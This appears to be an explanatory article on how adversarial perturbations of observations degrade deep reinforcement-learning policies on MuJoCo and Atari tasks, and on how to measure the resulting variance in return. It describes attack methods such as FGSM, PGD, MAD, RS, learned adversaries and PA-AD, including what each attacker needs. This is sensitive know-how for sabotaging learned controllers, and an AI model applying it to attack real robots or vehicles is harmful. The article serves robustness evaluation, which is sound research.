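# Reward variance of deep reinforcement-learning policies under adversarial attack

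## Policies, returns and attacks on observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to make higher rewards more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. This approach has produced programs that play video games and Go at a superhuman level, and researchers also apply it to robots, vehicles and power grids. However, it is well documented that a change to the input too small for a person to notice can alter a neural network's output. An attacker can use such changes to make a competent controller perform badly. The damage often varies between runs, so the controller may complete one and fail early in the next, and reward variance measures this variation.

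### The walking robot

Walker2d is a task in the physics simulator MuJoCo in which a flat, two-legged figure must walk to the right. By the standard definitions, given in *Part 1* of OpenAI's tutorial on the field, a state is a complete description of the simulated world at a given moment, while the observation that the controller receives may omit some information. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Walker2D*, the walker's observation consists of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, and nine velocities. It omits how far the walker has travelled. The policy is the learned rule, here a neural network, that turns those numbers into an action, which consists of six torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. The simulator applies the torques and computes the next state, and the cycle repeats every 0.008 seconds of simulated time.

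Each step also yields a reward of 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. An episode is one run from start to end. It lasts 1,000 steps unless the torso leaves the height range of 0.8 to 2 metres or tilts by more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees), which in practice means a fall. The return is the total reward of the episode. A walker that keeps up 3.5 metres per second for all 1,000 steps collects roughly 4,500 points, while one that moves just as fast but falls after 200 steps collects about 900. The task has no separate penalty for falling, but a fall lowers the return because the walker misses the reward from the remaining steps.

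Episodes differ because the simulator adds a small random offset to every starting position and velocity, and many policies also choose their actions partly at random. The return is therefore random. Standard training tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all possible episodes.

Training algorithms often weight later rewards less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

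G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Stanford's *RL Basics* gives the rule of thumb that rewards matter up to about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, or 0.8 seconds of walking. Experimenters usually report the undiscounted sum of rewards when they test a finished policy, and the returns quoted below are also undiscounted.

The literature on attacks often uses two further quantities. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the policy chooses every action. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the next action is a and the policy chooses every action after that. For a stumbling walker, V is low, and Q is higher for torques that prevent a fall than for torques that lead to one. Many training methods fit a second network, called the critic, to one of these functions alongside the policy.

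### Discrete and continuous actions

The other common test bed is a set of Atari 2600 games, in which the observation is an image and the action is one of a few joystick moves. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses a typical set-up, in which the input is the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels of brightness between 0 and 1, for 28,224 numbers in all. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every available move from this input and takes the move with the highest value.

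The walker sets a continuous torque at each joint rather than choosing from a list of moves. The two most common algorithms for continuous tasks in this literature are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable, while limiting how much the policy changes in each update. SAC trains the policy to choose actions with high values under a learned Q-function, and adds a bonus for keeping those actions varied. With both algorithms, the policy network typically outputs an average torque for each joint and a spread around it.

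The difference matters for attacks because a decision boundary, the set of observations at which the preferred action changes, exists only where the policy picks from a list. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, compare the policy's action probabilities before and after a change to the observation. For a DQN the gap is all or nothing: either the top move survives the change or another replaces it. For a continuous policy the gap grows gradually with the distance between the old torques and the new ones. (PPO can play Atari too, so the distinction belongs to the task's actions and not to the algorithm.)

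### Changing the observation and nothing else

In an observation attack, someone adds a small change δ to what the policy receives. The policy acts on the altered observation, while the world carries on from its true state:

action = π(o + δ), with every coordinate of δ between −ε and ε

The perturbation budget ε limits how much an attacker can change an observation. If an attacker falsifies the walker's tilt reading, the walker's actual tilt stays the same, and the walker falls only if the policy responds to the false reading with the wrong torques. Other research covers attackers who push the robot or alter its mass and friction, which does change the true state. The return is called the clean return when there is no attack and the attacked return when there is one.

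Attack budgets (ε) are hard to compare across tasks. On Atari, Zhang and colleagues allowed a change of 1/255 per pixel, which is one brightness step in an 8-bit image. For MuJoCo, they rescaled the observations and then set ε by task. In their tests of DDPG, another algorithm for continuous actions, ε ranged from 0.05 for the walker to 1.5 for Reacher, a simple robot arm. Some papers skip the rescaling. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies ε to the raw readings, so the same number means something different for an angle than for a velocity. A drop in return therefore means little unless the reader knows how the observations were scaled.

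### Attackers and what they must know

Random noise is the weakest attack. It draws each change at random within the budget, requires no knowledge of the policy, and serves mostly as a baseline.

Most of the stronger attacks use gradients. A gradient tells the attacker, for every input number, how a slight increase would move some output of the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from work on image classifiers, takes a loss J that rises as the network abandons its original action. It then shifts every input by the full budget in whichever direction raises J:

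δ = ε · sign(∇J)

For a linear function this is the best possible choice, and it moves the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An Atari policy has 28,224 inputs, which helps explain how changes too faint to see can add up to a different move. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of the same kind while staying within the budget. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack of Zhang and colleagues, a related method for continuous tasks, looks for the permitted observation that changes the torques the most. All of these attacks require the policy's weights or a substitute network that resembles the policy, and none of them checks whether the new action is harmful.

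Attacks on the value estimate use a Q-function to search for a false observation ŝ that makes Q(s, π(ŝ)) as low as possible, so that the policy responds to ŝ with an action that is bad in the true state s. The attacker therefore needs a critic as well as the policy, and the attack is weak if the critic is poor. PPO adds a further difficulty because it learns V but not Q. Minimising V(ŝ) produces an observation that resembles a low-value state, but it may not provoke a bad action. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed the robust Sarsa (RS) attack, which fits a new Q-function to recorded episodes of the trained policy and so does not need the original critic.

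A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that makes the policy choose a different action, whereas the attacks above fix ε and look for the most damage. The best-known version, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, was also first developed for image classifiers. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the techniques behind early attacks on policies. It normally uses the policy's gradients, and in this form it makes sense only where a decision boundary exists.

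Finally, the attacker can be a reinforcement learner. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) builds on the fact that a fixed policy and its environment form an ordinary learning problem for the attacker. The attacker's action is the perturbation, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. A worst-case attacker therefore exists in theory, and an algorithm such as PPO can approximate it. Training this adversary doesn't require the policy's weights or gradients, but it does require running the policy for many episodes and recording the true states and rewards.

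The same paper reports average returns over 50 episodes for a PPO walker with ε = 0.05. Returns varied widely between episodes, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Attack on the PPO walker | What the attacker needs | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4,472 |
| Critic attack | the critic from training | 3,424 |
| Random noise | only the budget | 3,007 |
| MAD | the policy's weights | 2,869 |
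| RS | the policy's weights and recorded episodes | 1,336 |
| Learned adversary | many trial runs, with states and rewards | 1,086 |

The critic attack did no more harm here than random noise, so withstanding it is weak evidence that a policy is robust. The gap between strong attacks was larger on Ant, a four-legged robot. RS cut the average return from 5,687 to 268 because the robot almost stopped moving. The learned adversary made it walk backwards, which lowered the average to −872.

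Individual policies also differ. The PPO walker in the 2020 paper kept 4,480 of its 4,620 points under random noise with the same budget, but RS reduced its score to 914. The differences are probably due in part to the training seed, the random number that fixes a training run, since the same method produces a different policy with another seed.

Neural networks are not the only source of fragility. Zhang and colleagues also solved a small grid maze exactly, using a table instead of a network, and let an adversary misreport the agent's position by one square. Although the agent's policy was optimal for the true maze, the agent repeatedly walked into a trap. A smoother network would not have prevented this, but a policy that remembered past observations earned close to the full reward under the same adversary.

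### From 2017 to the present

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, date the first reports of attacks on deep reinforcement learning to early 2017, one their own and the other by Huang and colleagues. They separate the subject from ordinary safety work because a driving policy that provably avoids collisions can still collide if someone tampers with its sensors.

Huang and colleagues attacked trained policies for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained five policies per game with each of three algorithms, DQN, TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) and A3C (which learns from several copies of the game in parallel). They kept up to three of the best and averaged ten episodes for each result. In many cases, FGSM with ε = 0.001 cut the average return by half or more. This ε is about a quarter of one brightness step, so the altered image becomes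 identical to the original when stored in 8 bits. The result is strong evidence of sensitivity but weaker evidence of a practical threat, because an attacker would have to write directly to the network's input rather than go through an ordinary 8-bit camera. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by allowing changes of a full brightness step, which can survive 8-bit storage. With ten rounds of PGD, their standard DQN went from winning Pong 21–0 to losing it 21–0.

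DQN policies were more fragile than the other two kinds, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues also let the attacker concentrate the same total budget on a few pixels, which did the most damage. In Pong, the most effective change of this kind added a fake ball below the real one. They then tested an attacker who had no access to the policy's weights and had to compute perturbations on a separate policy for the same game. The attack was weaker when the separate policy came from another training run of the same algorithm, and weaker still when it came from a different algorithm. It still lowered the return significantly in most games.

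In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (2017), Jernej Kos and Dawn Song studied how an attacker might choose perturbations more effectively. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes their attacks as limited to certain steps of the episode, and Zhang and colleagues (2020) note that they used the value function to guide the search. Kos and Song also retrained policies on attacked Pong frames and found that the policies became more resistant. Zhang and colleagues call those results preliminary and the attacks used weak. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) similarly reports that policies that resisted the attacks of 2020 were not robust enough against stronger ones.

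Research has since extended well beyond attacks on observations. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys work from 2021 to 2025 and sorts attacks by whether they target the state, the reward, the action or the model itself. Observation attacks remain among the most studied, and Atari and MuJoCo are still the usual test beds. The newer attacks in the survey tend to require less knowledge. One of them, by Yamabe and colleagues, steers SAC policies for robot arms and simulated driving without access to the policy. In the 2026 work on robotic controllers, the attacker has even less, only recordings of the task done safely, which need not come from the policy under attack. Keeping the weights secret was already doubtful protection in 2021, when the learned adversary did more damage without them than the gradient attacks did with them in all four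 MuJoCo tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested.

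## What reward variance means and how to measure it

For a given policy, attacker and task, the return varies from one episode to the next, but the expected return is a single number. An experimenter's estimate of the expected return also varies, because another batch of episodes would give a slightly different average. People sometimes describe the instability of an attacked policy as the "variance of its expected reward", but this is inaccurate for a single policy.

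The variance of the return G is its average squared distance from the expected return μ. The standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance and is easier to read, because its unit is points, like the return itself:

Var(G) = E[(G − μ)²], σ = √Var(G)

The average reward over n independent episodes has a standard deviation of σ/√n, called the standard error, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward from a single episode. Running more episodes shrinks the standard error towards zero but doesn't shrink σ, which is a property of the policy and its attacker. A small standard error means that the average is a precise estimate, and even an erratic policy can have one if it is tested over enough episodes.

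### Four sources of spread

Suppose that a paper gives an attacked return as 2,000 ± 800. The 800 points could come from at least four places.

Returns differ between episodes even when the policy and the attacker stay the same. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured this spread for policies that were not under attack. They trained ten policies with each of three algorithms on five Atari games, then ran each policy for 100 games. Scores varied widely even though they left out the random action repeats that researchers often add to make Atari less predictable. On Breakout, one algorithm's scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level.

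Policies also differ between training seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. Although both groups used the same algorithm, their learning curves were so far apart that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which researchers would normally take as strong evidence that two algorithms differ. Such misleading comparisons were probably common, since all the deep reinforcement-learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

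The choice of attacker also matters. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested several learned attackers against the same PPO walker with the same budget. Their method, IMAP, gives a learned attacker a bonus for exploring, which differs across its four versions. The version that rewards reaching states the attacker has rarely visited cut the average return to 895, while the one that rewards pulling the walker back towards its starting state left it at 2,966.

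Finally, training the same kind of attacker twice produces two different attackers, just as it does with policies. Papers rarely report this spread. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 learned adversaries against each policy, but they changed the learning rates and other settings between runs and reported only the lowest average reward. Their results therefore don't show how much two runs with identical settings would differ. FGSM has no training stage, so it doesn't add this variance.

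For security purposes, the worst result across attack methods is more useful than the average, because an attacker with several methods will use whichever works best. This makes differences between methods unlike the noise from starting positions, which the simulator draws at random.

### Adding the sources together

The law of total variance splits an overall variance into parts. For a training seed S it reads:

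Var(G) = E[Var(G | S)] + Var(E[G | S])

E[Var(G | S)] is the variance in return between episodes of one policy, averaged over policies. Var(E[G | S]) is the variance in expected return between policies. Each seed produces a policy with its own expected return, so "variance of expected reward" can legitimately refer to this second quantity.

For example, two equally likely seeds might produce policies with mean returns of 3,000 and 1,000, each with a standard deviation of 200 between episodes. The variance between episodes is then 200² = 40,000. Each mean lies 1,000 points from the overall mean of 2,000, so the variance between seeds is 1,000² = 1,000,000. The total variance is 1,040,000, which gives a standard deviation of about 1,020, and the seeds account for 96% of the variance.

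Each of these two policies is consistent, with returns within a few hundred points of its own mean in nearly every episode. A single policy could instead collect around 3,000 points in half its episodes and around 1,000 in the rest, with the same 200-point scatter around each level. Its standard deviation would also be about 1,020, but its operator could not predict which level the next episode would reach.

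Clary and colleagues found both patterns in their unattacked policies. On Q\*bert, the scores of individual policies trained with A2C (a close relative of A3C) had two peaks. On Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only after pooling the scores of all ten policies. Scores near the Q\*bert average of 2,425 were among the rarest, even though the standard error was only 54. The other two algorithms showed no double peak on Q\*bert, so the game was probably not the cause.

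The law extends to all four sources. Write A for the attack method and R for one run of training the attacker:

| Term | Source of the spread |
|---|---|
| E[Var(G \| S, A, R)] | episodes |
| E[Var(E[G \| S, A, R] \| S, A)] | runs of attacker training |
| E[Var(E[G \| S, A] \| S)] | attack methods |
| Var(E[G \| S]) | training seeds |

The four terms add up to Var(G). An experimenter who uses only one attack method can drop the term for attack methods. Estimating the other three requires several policies, several separately trained attackers for each policy, and several episodes for each policy-attacker pair.

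The split also determines how precisely an experiment can measure a training method's average performance. With k seeds and m episodes per seed, the squared standard error is the between-seed variance divided by k, plus the within-policy variance divided by km. If the between-seed standard deviation is 1,000 and the within-policy one is 200, then five seeds with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 447. An experimenter who treats the 500 episodes as independent would report 46, about a tenth of the correct figure. Running the same five policies for more episodes would barely reduce the error, because almost all the uncertainty comes from having only five of them.

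### What follows the ± sign

Papers report different quantities after the ± sign. The table shows three published results for policies that were not under attack, each with its conversion. The Breakout conversion assumes that the standard error was calculated over all 1,000 games.

| Printed result | Meaning of the ± | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| 4,472 ± 635, PPO walker (Zhang and colleagues) | standard deviation over 50 episodes of one policy | standard error of 90 |
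| 2,201 ± 323, PPO on HalfCheetah (Henderson and colleagues) | standard error over five seeds | standard deviation between seeds of about 720 |
| 209.3 ± 3.2, Breakout (Clary and colleagues) | standard error over games | standard deviation of about 100 |

A standard error multiplied by √n gives the standard deviation, where n is the number of episodes or seeds averaged. For example, a normalised score with a standard error of 0.107 over 10 episodes has a standard deviation of about 0.34. The conversion doesn't change the source of the spread, so multiplying a standard error over five seeds by √5 gives the spread between seeds, which can't be used to calculate the spread between episodes.

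Standard errors also help show whether two attacks differ in their effect. The PPO walker's mean reward was 3,007 under random noise and 2,869 under the MAD attack, with standard deviations of 1,200 and 1,271 over 50 episodes each. The difference is 138 points with a standard error of about 250, so there is no good reason to think from these figures that MAD harmed this walker more than random noise did.

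To account for differences between seeds, Zhang and colleagues reported a median agent. They trained 21 policies with each method (11 in some earlier experiments) and attacked all of them with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and RS. They then ranked the policies by their lowest average return and reported the middle one. Reporting the median is much better than reporting the best run, and a few failed training runs can't distort it. However, half of the policies are less robust than the one in the table, and the table doesn't show by how much, because the ± describes only the episodes of the chosen policy. The ranking also left out the learned adversary, the strongest attack in most of their tests, so the median policy under the other four attacks may not be the median under that one.

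When 21 policies are sorted by attacked return, the 6th and 16th values form a confidence interval of about 97% for the true median, whatever the shape of the distribution. Reporting this interval along with the lowest value would show how uncertain the median is and how badly an unlucky training run can turn out.

### Noisy training as an explanation

Zheng and colleagues attribute the large standard deviations in their results for learned attackers mainly to noise in policy-gradient estimation. Algorithms such as PPO use a limited sample of episodes to estimate which changes to the network would raise the return, so two training runs can produce different policies. Zheng and colleagues train the IMAP attackers with PPO, so they consider the spread unsurprising, and they note that earlier work on learned attackers reported it too.

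This mechanism explains why two trained attackers might differ. It is a weaker explanation of why a single trained attacker succeeds in some episodes and fails in others, because gradient estimation ends when training ends. At most, it contributes indirectly by producing a half-competent attacker whose attempts sometimes fail. The standard deviations cover 300 episodes, but the paper doesn't state how many separately trained attackers contributed to each one. If only one did, the figure can't include differences between training runs.

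The results allow a rough test. If noisy attacker training were the main cause, the spread should be small when there is no trained attacker and large when there is one. For the PPO policy on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the standard deviation was 542 without an attack and 793 under random noise. Under each of five learned attackers it was 2, with an average return of 80. The walker's standard deviation was 635 without an attack, 1,200 under random noise, and between 160 and 956 under the learned attackers. (The unattacked and random-noise figures match those of Zhang and colleagues to the digit, so they probably come from the earlier 50-episode tests. The Hopper gap is far too large for that to matter.)

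Noise in attacker training is a more plausible explanation for some policies with defences against attack. The reward of one such walker had a standard deviation of 12 without an attack and more than 1,100 under three of the five learned attackers. But an attack that makes the walker fall in only some episodes would produce the same pattern, even if every training run gave an identical attacker. Separating the two causes would require training several attackers with the same settings, running each for many episodes against one policy, and applying the law of total variance. Based on the published figures, noise in attacker training may contribute to the spread, but it can't be the general cause.

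### Choosing the strongest attacker

Zheng and colleagues add that the variance hardly matters in practice, since an attacker can train several adversaries with different seeds and keep the best. This is true for the attacker, but keeping the best creates a statistical problem for someone measuring robustness.

Suppose that 100 attackers are equally strong, and that the walker's returns under each have a standard deviation of 516, the figure for the learned adversary in 2021. Each 50-episode average then has a standard error of 73. By chance, the lowest of the 100 averages will typically be about 2.5 standard errors, or 180 points, below the true mean. Reporting that average makes the policy look weaker than it is. Real attackers differ in strength, which usually reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

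Clary and colleagues describe the same problem in choosing the best of several policies. The bias grows with the number of candidates and the variability of their scores, and shrinks with more test episodes. Selection also favours variable candidates, because their averages are more likely to be extreme. When two defences are compared, the more erratic policy therefore receives the larger penalty, even if both have the same true mean under attack.

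The remedy is to choose the attacker on one set of episodes and measure the return on another. A few hundred fresh episodes take little compute compared with training 100 adversaries. Zhang and colleagues describe no second test, so their lowest averages are probably somewhat too low, which makes the policies look less safe than they are. Testing with too few or too weak attackers has the more dangerous effect of overstating a policy's return under attack, possibly by thousands of points, so a large search followed by a fresh test is better than a small search.

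*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes part of this remedy. It searches automatically for strong attacks on world-model agents, which learn to predict how their environment will develop and use those predictions to choose actions. The search tries many combinations of attack method, budget and number of optimisation steps. It first tests each combination on a few episodes, then reruns the most promising ones on more. In all four variants of the search that were compared, the average drop in return was smaller at the end than in the first round (for the full method, 0.665 of the clean return against 0.770). Selection bias in the early tests would produce this pattern, although other differences between the rounds might also contribute.

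### Variability in an attack's score

WMAttack is also unusual because it counts variability when it scores an attack. Guo and colleagues define it as the standard deviation of the return over repeated attacked episodes, relative to the clean return:

V = σ(attacked returns) / (|clean return| + 1)

The full score of an attack is

U = D + 0.25F − 0.15 log(1 + T) − 0.05V

D is the average drop in return, divided by the same denominator used for V. F is the share of steps at which the attack changes the agent's action, and T is the running time of the test.

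The division makes spreads comparable between tasks with very different rewards. The PPO walker under the learned adversary has V = 516/4,473, or about 0.12, and D is about 0.76. The deduction for variability is then a negligible 0.006. This deduction will rarely be large. If attacked returns lie between zero and the clean return, their standard deviation can't exceed half the clean return, so the deduction is at most 0.025. Variability therefore does little more than break ties between attacks that are otherwise equally good.

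The minus sign suits a tool meant to find reliable attacks, but it makes U misleading as a measure of instability. U subtracts more for variability when an attack makes a robot fall in half its episodes than when it makes the robot fall every time, and it may subtract nothing when an attack never works. A study of reward variance should therefore report V separately, next to D.

### A protocol for attacked policies

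A sound test uses several policies per training method, each trained from its own seed, and keeps their weights fixed throughout. Henderson and colleagues suggest a power analysis instead of a particular number of seeds. This analysis estimates how many runs an experiment needs to detect a difference of a given size. Once the policies are trained, the experimenter selects the strongest attacker for each one and runs fresh episodes, as described above. Clary and colleagues point out that extra episodes take far less compute than extra training runs, so there is little reason to stop at 10 or 50 episodes.

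Fifty episodes are too few to rule out a serious failure rate. A policy that fails with probability p gets through 50 independent episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 6%. Fifty episodes without a failure therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the policy fails in no more than about one episode in 17. This upper limit is roughly 3/n for n episodes without a failure, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 episodes and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

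Small samples can miss the variance altogether. For example, a walker that scores 4,500 points in 98% of episodes and falls early with 900 points in the other 2% would have a true standard deviation of about 500. However, 36% of 50-episode tests would contain no fall and would give a standard deviation of zero.

The experimenter should repeat the test at several perturbation budgets, including zero, and plot the results against the budget. Results from a single budget can be misleading, since a policy may be steady at one ε and erratic at a slightly larger one. It also helps to include a budget so large that any policy should fail. If the return stays high there, the attack is probably broken.

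At each budget, the mean and the standard deviation leave out the shape of the distribution. Compare two policies, both with a mean of 4,320 and a standard deviation of about 785:

| | Returns | Worst 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4,500 in 95% of episodes, 900 in 5% | 900 |
| Policy B | about 5,105 in half, about 3,535 in half | about 3,535 |

Policy A occasionally falls and policy B never does. Quantiles bring out the difference. The 5% quantile is the return that the policy fails to exceed in 5% of episodes, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return of that worst share:

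CVaR₅% = E[G | G ≤ the 5% quantile]

This formula holds for continuous returns. With a finite sample, an experimenter sorts the returns and averages the lowest 5%. In a sample of 50 episodes, the lowest 5% is only two or three, so a useful estimate needs a sample of hundreds. CVaR can also serve as a training objective, but here it is only a measurement.

When training methods are compared across many seeds or tasks, a few extreme results can dominate the mean. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. In WMAttack's results for the world-model agent DreamerV3, the average normalised drop over 26 Atari games was 1.03, but one game, Private Eye, contributed a drop of 7.15 because its attacked score fell far below zero. The interquartile mean of the 26 drops is only about 0.80. For the better of the two rival search methods, the mean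 is 0.50 and the interquartile mean is about 0.36, so WMAttack leads on both measures. The interquartile mean is unsuitable for the episodes of a single attacked policy, though, because it would discard the falls in reward that the test is supposed to find.

A bootstrap interval shows how uncertain such a figure is. The method resamples the original seeds with repeats allowed, then resamples episodes within each chosen seed and recalculates the statistic. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval. Pooling all the episodes instead would wrongly treat them as independent. Henderson and colleagues used 10,000 bootstrap samples for their unattacked policies. Their PPO walkers averaged 2,926, with a 95% interval from 2,514 to 3,361, and DDPG on HalfCheetah averaged 5,037, with an interval from 3,664 to 6,574. Even these wide intervals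 may be too narrow, since they generally used only five seeds per result and resampling adds no new seeds.

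## When attacks raise the variance and when they lower it

An attack is meant to lower the average return, and would naturally be expected to make returns more variable too. We can test this with figures that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, which give a standard deviation for every average. On each of four MuJoCo tasks, they attacked a standard PPO policy and a second policy, called robust below, trained using PPO with an added penalty for changing its actions when the observation shifts slightly. Each policy ran for 50 episodes without an attack and 50 more under each of six attacks.

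The six attacks are the critic attack, random noise, MAD, RS, the learned adversary and the snooping attack. The snooping attack doesn't need the policy's weights. The attacker records the policy's observations and actions over 100 episodes, trains a second network to imitate the policy, and then attacks the policy with the perturbations that MAD finds for the imitator.

| Policy | No attack | Critic | Random | MAD | Snooping | RS | Learned |
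|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard | 3,167 ± 521 | 1,464 ± 523 | 2,101 ± 793 | 1,410 ± 655 | 2,234 ± 1,103 | 794 ± 238 | 636 ± 9 |
| Hopper, robust | 3,705 ± 2 | 3,789 ± 15 | 2,710 ± 801 | 2,652 ± 835 | 2,509 ± 838 | 1,130 ± 42 | 1,076 ± 791 |
| Walker, standard | 4,472 ± 635 | 3,424 ± 1,295 | 3,007 ± 1,200 | 2,869 ± 1,271 | 2,786 ± 962 | 1,336 ± 654 | 1,086 ± 516 |
| Walker, robust | 4,487 ± 61 | 4,875 ± 30 | 4,867 ± 39 | 3,668 ± 1,789 | 3,928 ± 1,661 | 3,808 ± 138 | 2,908 ± 1,136 |
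| Ant, standard | 5,687 ± 758 | 4,934 ± 1,022 | 5,261 ± 1,005 | 1,759 ± 828 | 3,668 ± 547 | 268 ± 227 | −872 ± 436 |
| Ant, robust | 4,292 ± 384 | 4,805 ± 128 | 4,986 ± 452 | 4,662 ± 522 | 4,079 ± 768 | 3,412 ± 1,755 | 2,511 ± 1,117 |
| HalfCheetah, standard | 7,117 ± 98 | 5,761 ± 119 | 5,486 ± 1,378 | 1,836 ± 866 | 1,637 ± 843 | 489 ± 758 | −660 ± 219 |
| HalfCheetah, robust | 3,632 ± 20 | 3,589 ± 21 | 3,619 ± 18 | 3,624 ± 23 | 3,616 ± 21 | 3,283 ± 20 | 3,028 ± 23 |

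For the standard HalfCheetah policy, random noise raised the standard deviation of the reward 14-fold, from 98 to 1,378. The learned adversary lowered the average reward far more, but the standard deviation was only 219. The standard Hopper policy had a standard deviation of 521 without an attack, 793 under random noise, and 9 under the learned adversary, which made it fail in almost the same way every time. The same kind of adversary raised the robust Hopper policy's standard deviation from 2 to 791 and lowered its average reward from 3,705 to 1,076.

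The standard deviation is higher than the clean one in 37 of the 48 attacked cases (36 with the clean Hopper figure of 542 given elsewhere in the same paper). This count overstates how general the increase is, because some of the differences are as small as 21 against 20. With 50 episodes each, two estimates of the same standard deviation can easily differ by a third through chance. If only changes by a factor of 1.4 or more count, the standard deviation rose in 24 cases and fell in seven, and the other 17 changed too little to classify.

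The amount of return lost separates most of the increases from the decreases. Of the 24 increases, 17 occurred under attacks that left the policy with between 58% and 95% of its clean return. The other seven belong to the robust Hopper and the standard HalfCheetah, whose clean standard deviations of 2 and 98 had little room to fall. Of the seven decreases, four occurred under attacks that removed about three quarters of the return or more, and three under attacks that did not reduce it.

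Whether an attack raises or lowers the standard deviation of reward also depends partly on how erratic the policy already is without the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested the RS attack on one walker at several points during its training. At 40% of training, the attack raised the standard deviation from 174 to 347. At 60%, it lowered it from 988 to 531, because the unattacked walker had become erratic by then.

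### A model with two outcomes

A simple model accounts for the rise and the fall. Suppose that a good episode always returns H, a failed one always returns L, and an attacked episode fails with probability p. The mean is then H − p(H − L). A good episode lies p(H − L) above the mean and a failed one lies (1 − p)(H − L) below it. Weighting the squared distances by their probabilities gives

Var(G) = (1 − p) · p²(H − L)² + p · (1 − p)²(H − L)² = p(1 − p)(H − L)²

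With H = 3,700 and L = 1,000, which are close to the robust Hopper's returns, the model gives these values:

| Share of episodes that fail (p) | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,700 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3,673 | 269 |
| 0.25 | 3,025 | 1,169 |
| 0.5 | 2,350 | 1,350 |
| 0.75 | 1,675 | 1,169 |
| 0.99 | 1,027 | 269 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |

The standard deviation peaks when half the episodes fail and returns to zero when all of them do. It is the same at a failure probability of p = 0.01 as at p = 0.99, so we can't use it alone to tell a policy that almost never fails from one that almost always does.

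The standard deviation also rises much faster than the mean falls. One failure in 100 episodes lowers the mean by less than 1% but raises the standard deviation from 0 to 269. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* contains a likely example, a robustly trained SAC walker that scored 5,840 ± 21 without an attack and 5,180 ± 808 under the worst attack in the paper. If the ± is the standard deviation across episodes, the mean fell by 11% while the standard deviation rose 38-fold.

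In real episodes, reward also varies within each outcome. By the law of total variance, this scatter adds to p(1 − p)(H − L)², and it is the only source of variance when every episode fails. For the standard Hopper under the learned adversary, the scatter was just 9 points.

The collapse doesn't depend on there being exactly two outcomes. Let M be the highest possible return and m the lowest. Every return G lies between them, so (M − G)(G − m) is never negative. Its average is (M − μ)(μ − m) − Var(G), which can't be negative either, and therefore

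Var(G) ≤ (M − μ)(μ − m)

The two sides are equal only when every episode ends with either the lowest or the highest possible return. As the mean approaches the lowest possible return, the right-hand side approaches zero, so the variance does too. For example, a game of Pong ends with a score between −21 and 21. A policy that averages −21 has lost every game without winning a point, so its standard deviation is zero.

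### Stronger attacks on the same policies

If the model is right, replacing a partly successful attack with a stronger one should often make returns steadier. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) provides data to check this. In its attack, PA-AD, a reinforcement learner chooses the direction in which to push the policy's action, and a gradient-based search then finds the permitted observation that pushes it furthest that way. This makes the learner's task much smaller on Atari, where it picks one of a few joystick moves instead of setting 28,224 pixel values itself. However, the attacker needs the policy's weights.

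Sun and colleagues included the robust policies from the earlier tests, and in two of them the variance fell as predicted, because the policies failed more consistently. The robust Hopper's reward went from 1,076 ± 791 under the learned adversary to 856 ± 21 under PA-AD, and the robust walker's went from 2,908 ± 1,136 to 1,042 ± 153.

The Atari results are more precise because each covers 1,000 episodes. An unattacked DQN won Pong with a score of 21 ± 0. It scored −10 ± 4 under an attack that makes its preferred move less likely, and −21 ± 0 under PA-AD. On RoadRunner, another DQN scored 46,278 ± 4,447 without an attack. The critic attack reduced this to 5,765 ± 12,331, with a standard deviation more than twice the mean, and PA-AD reduced it to 0 ± 0.

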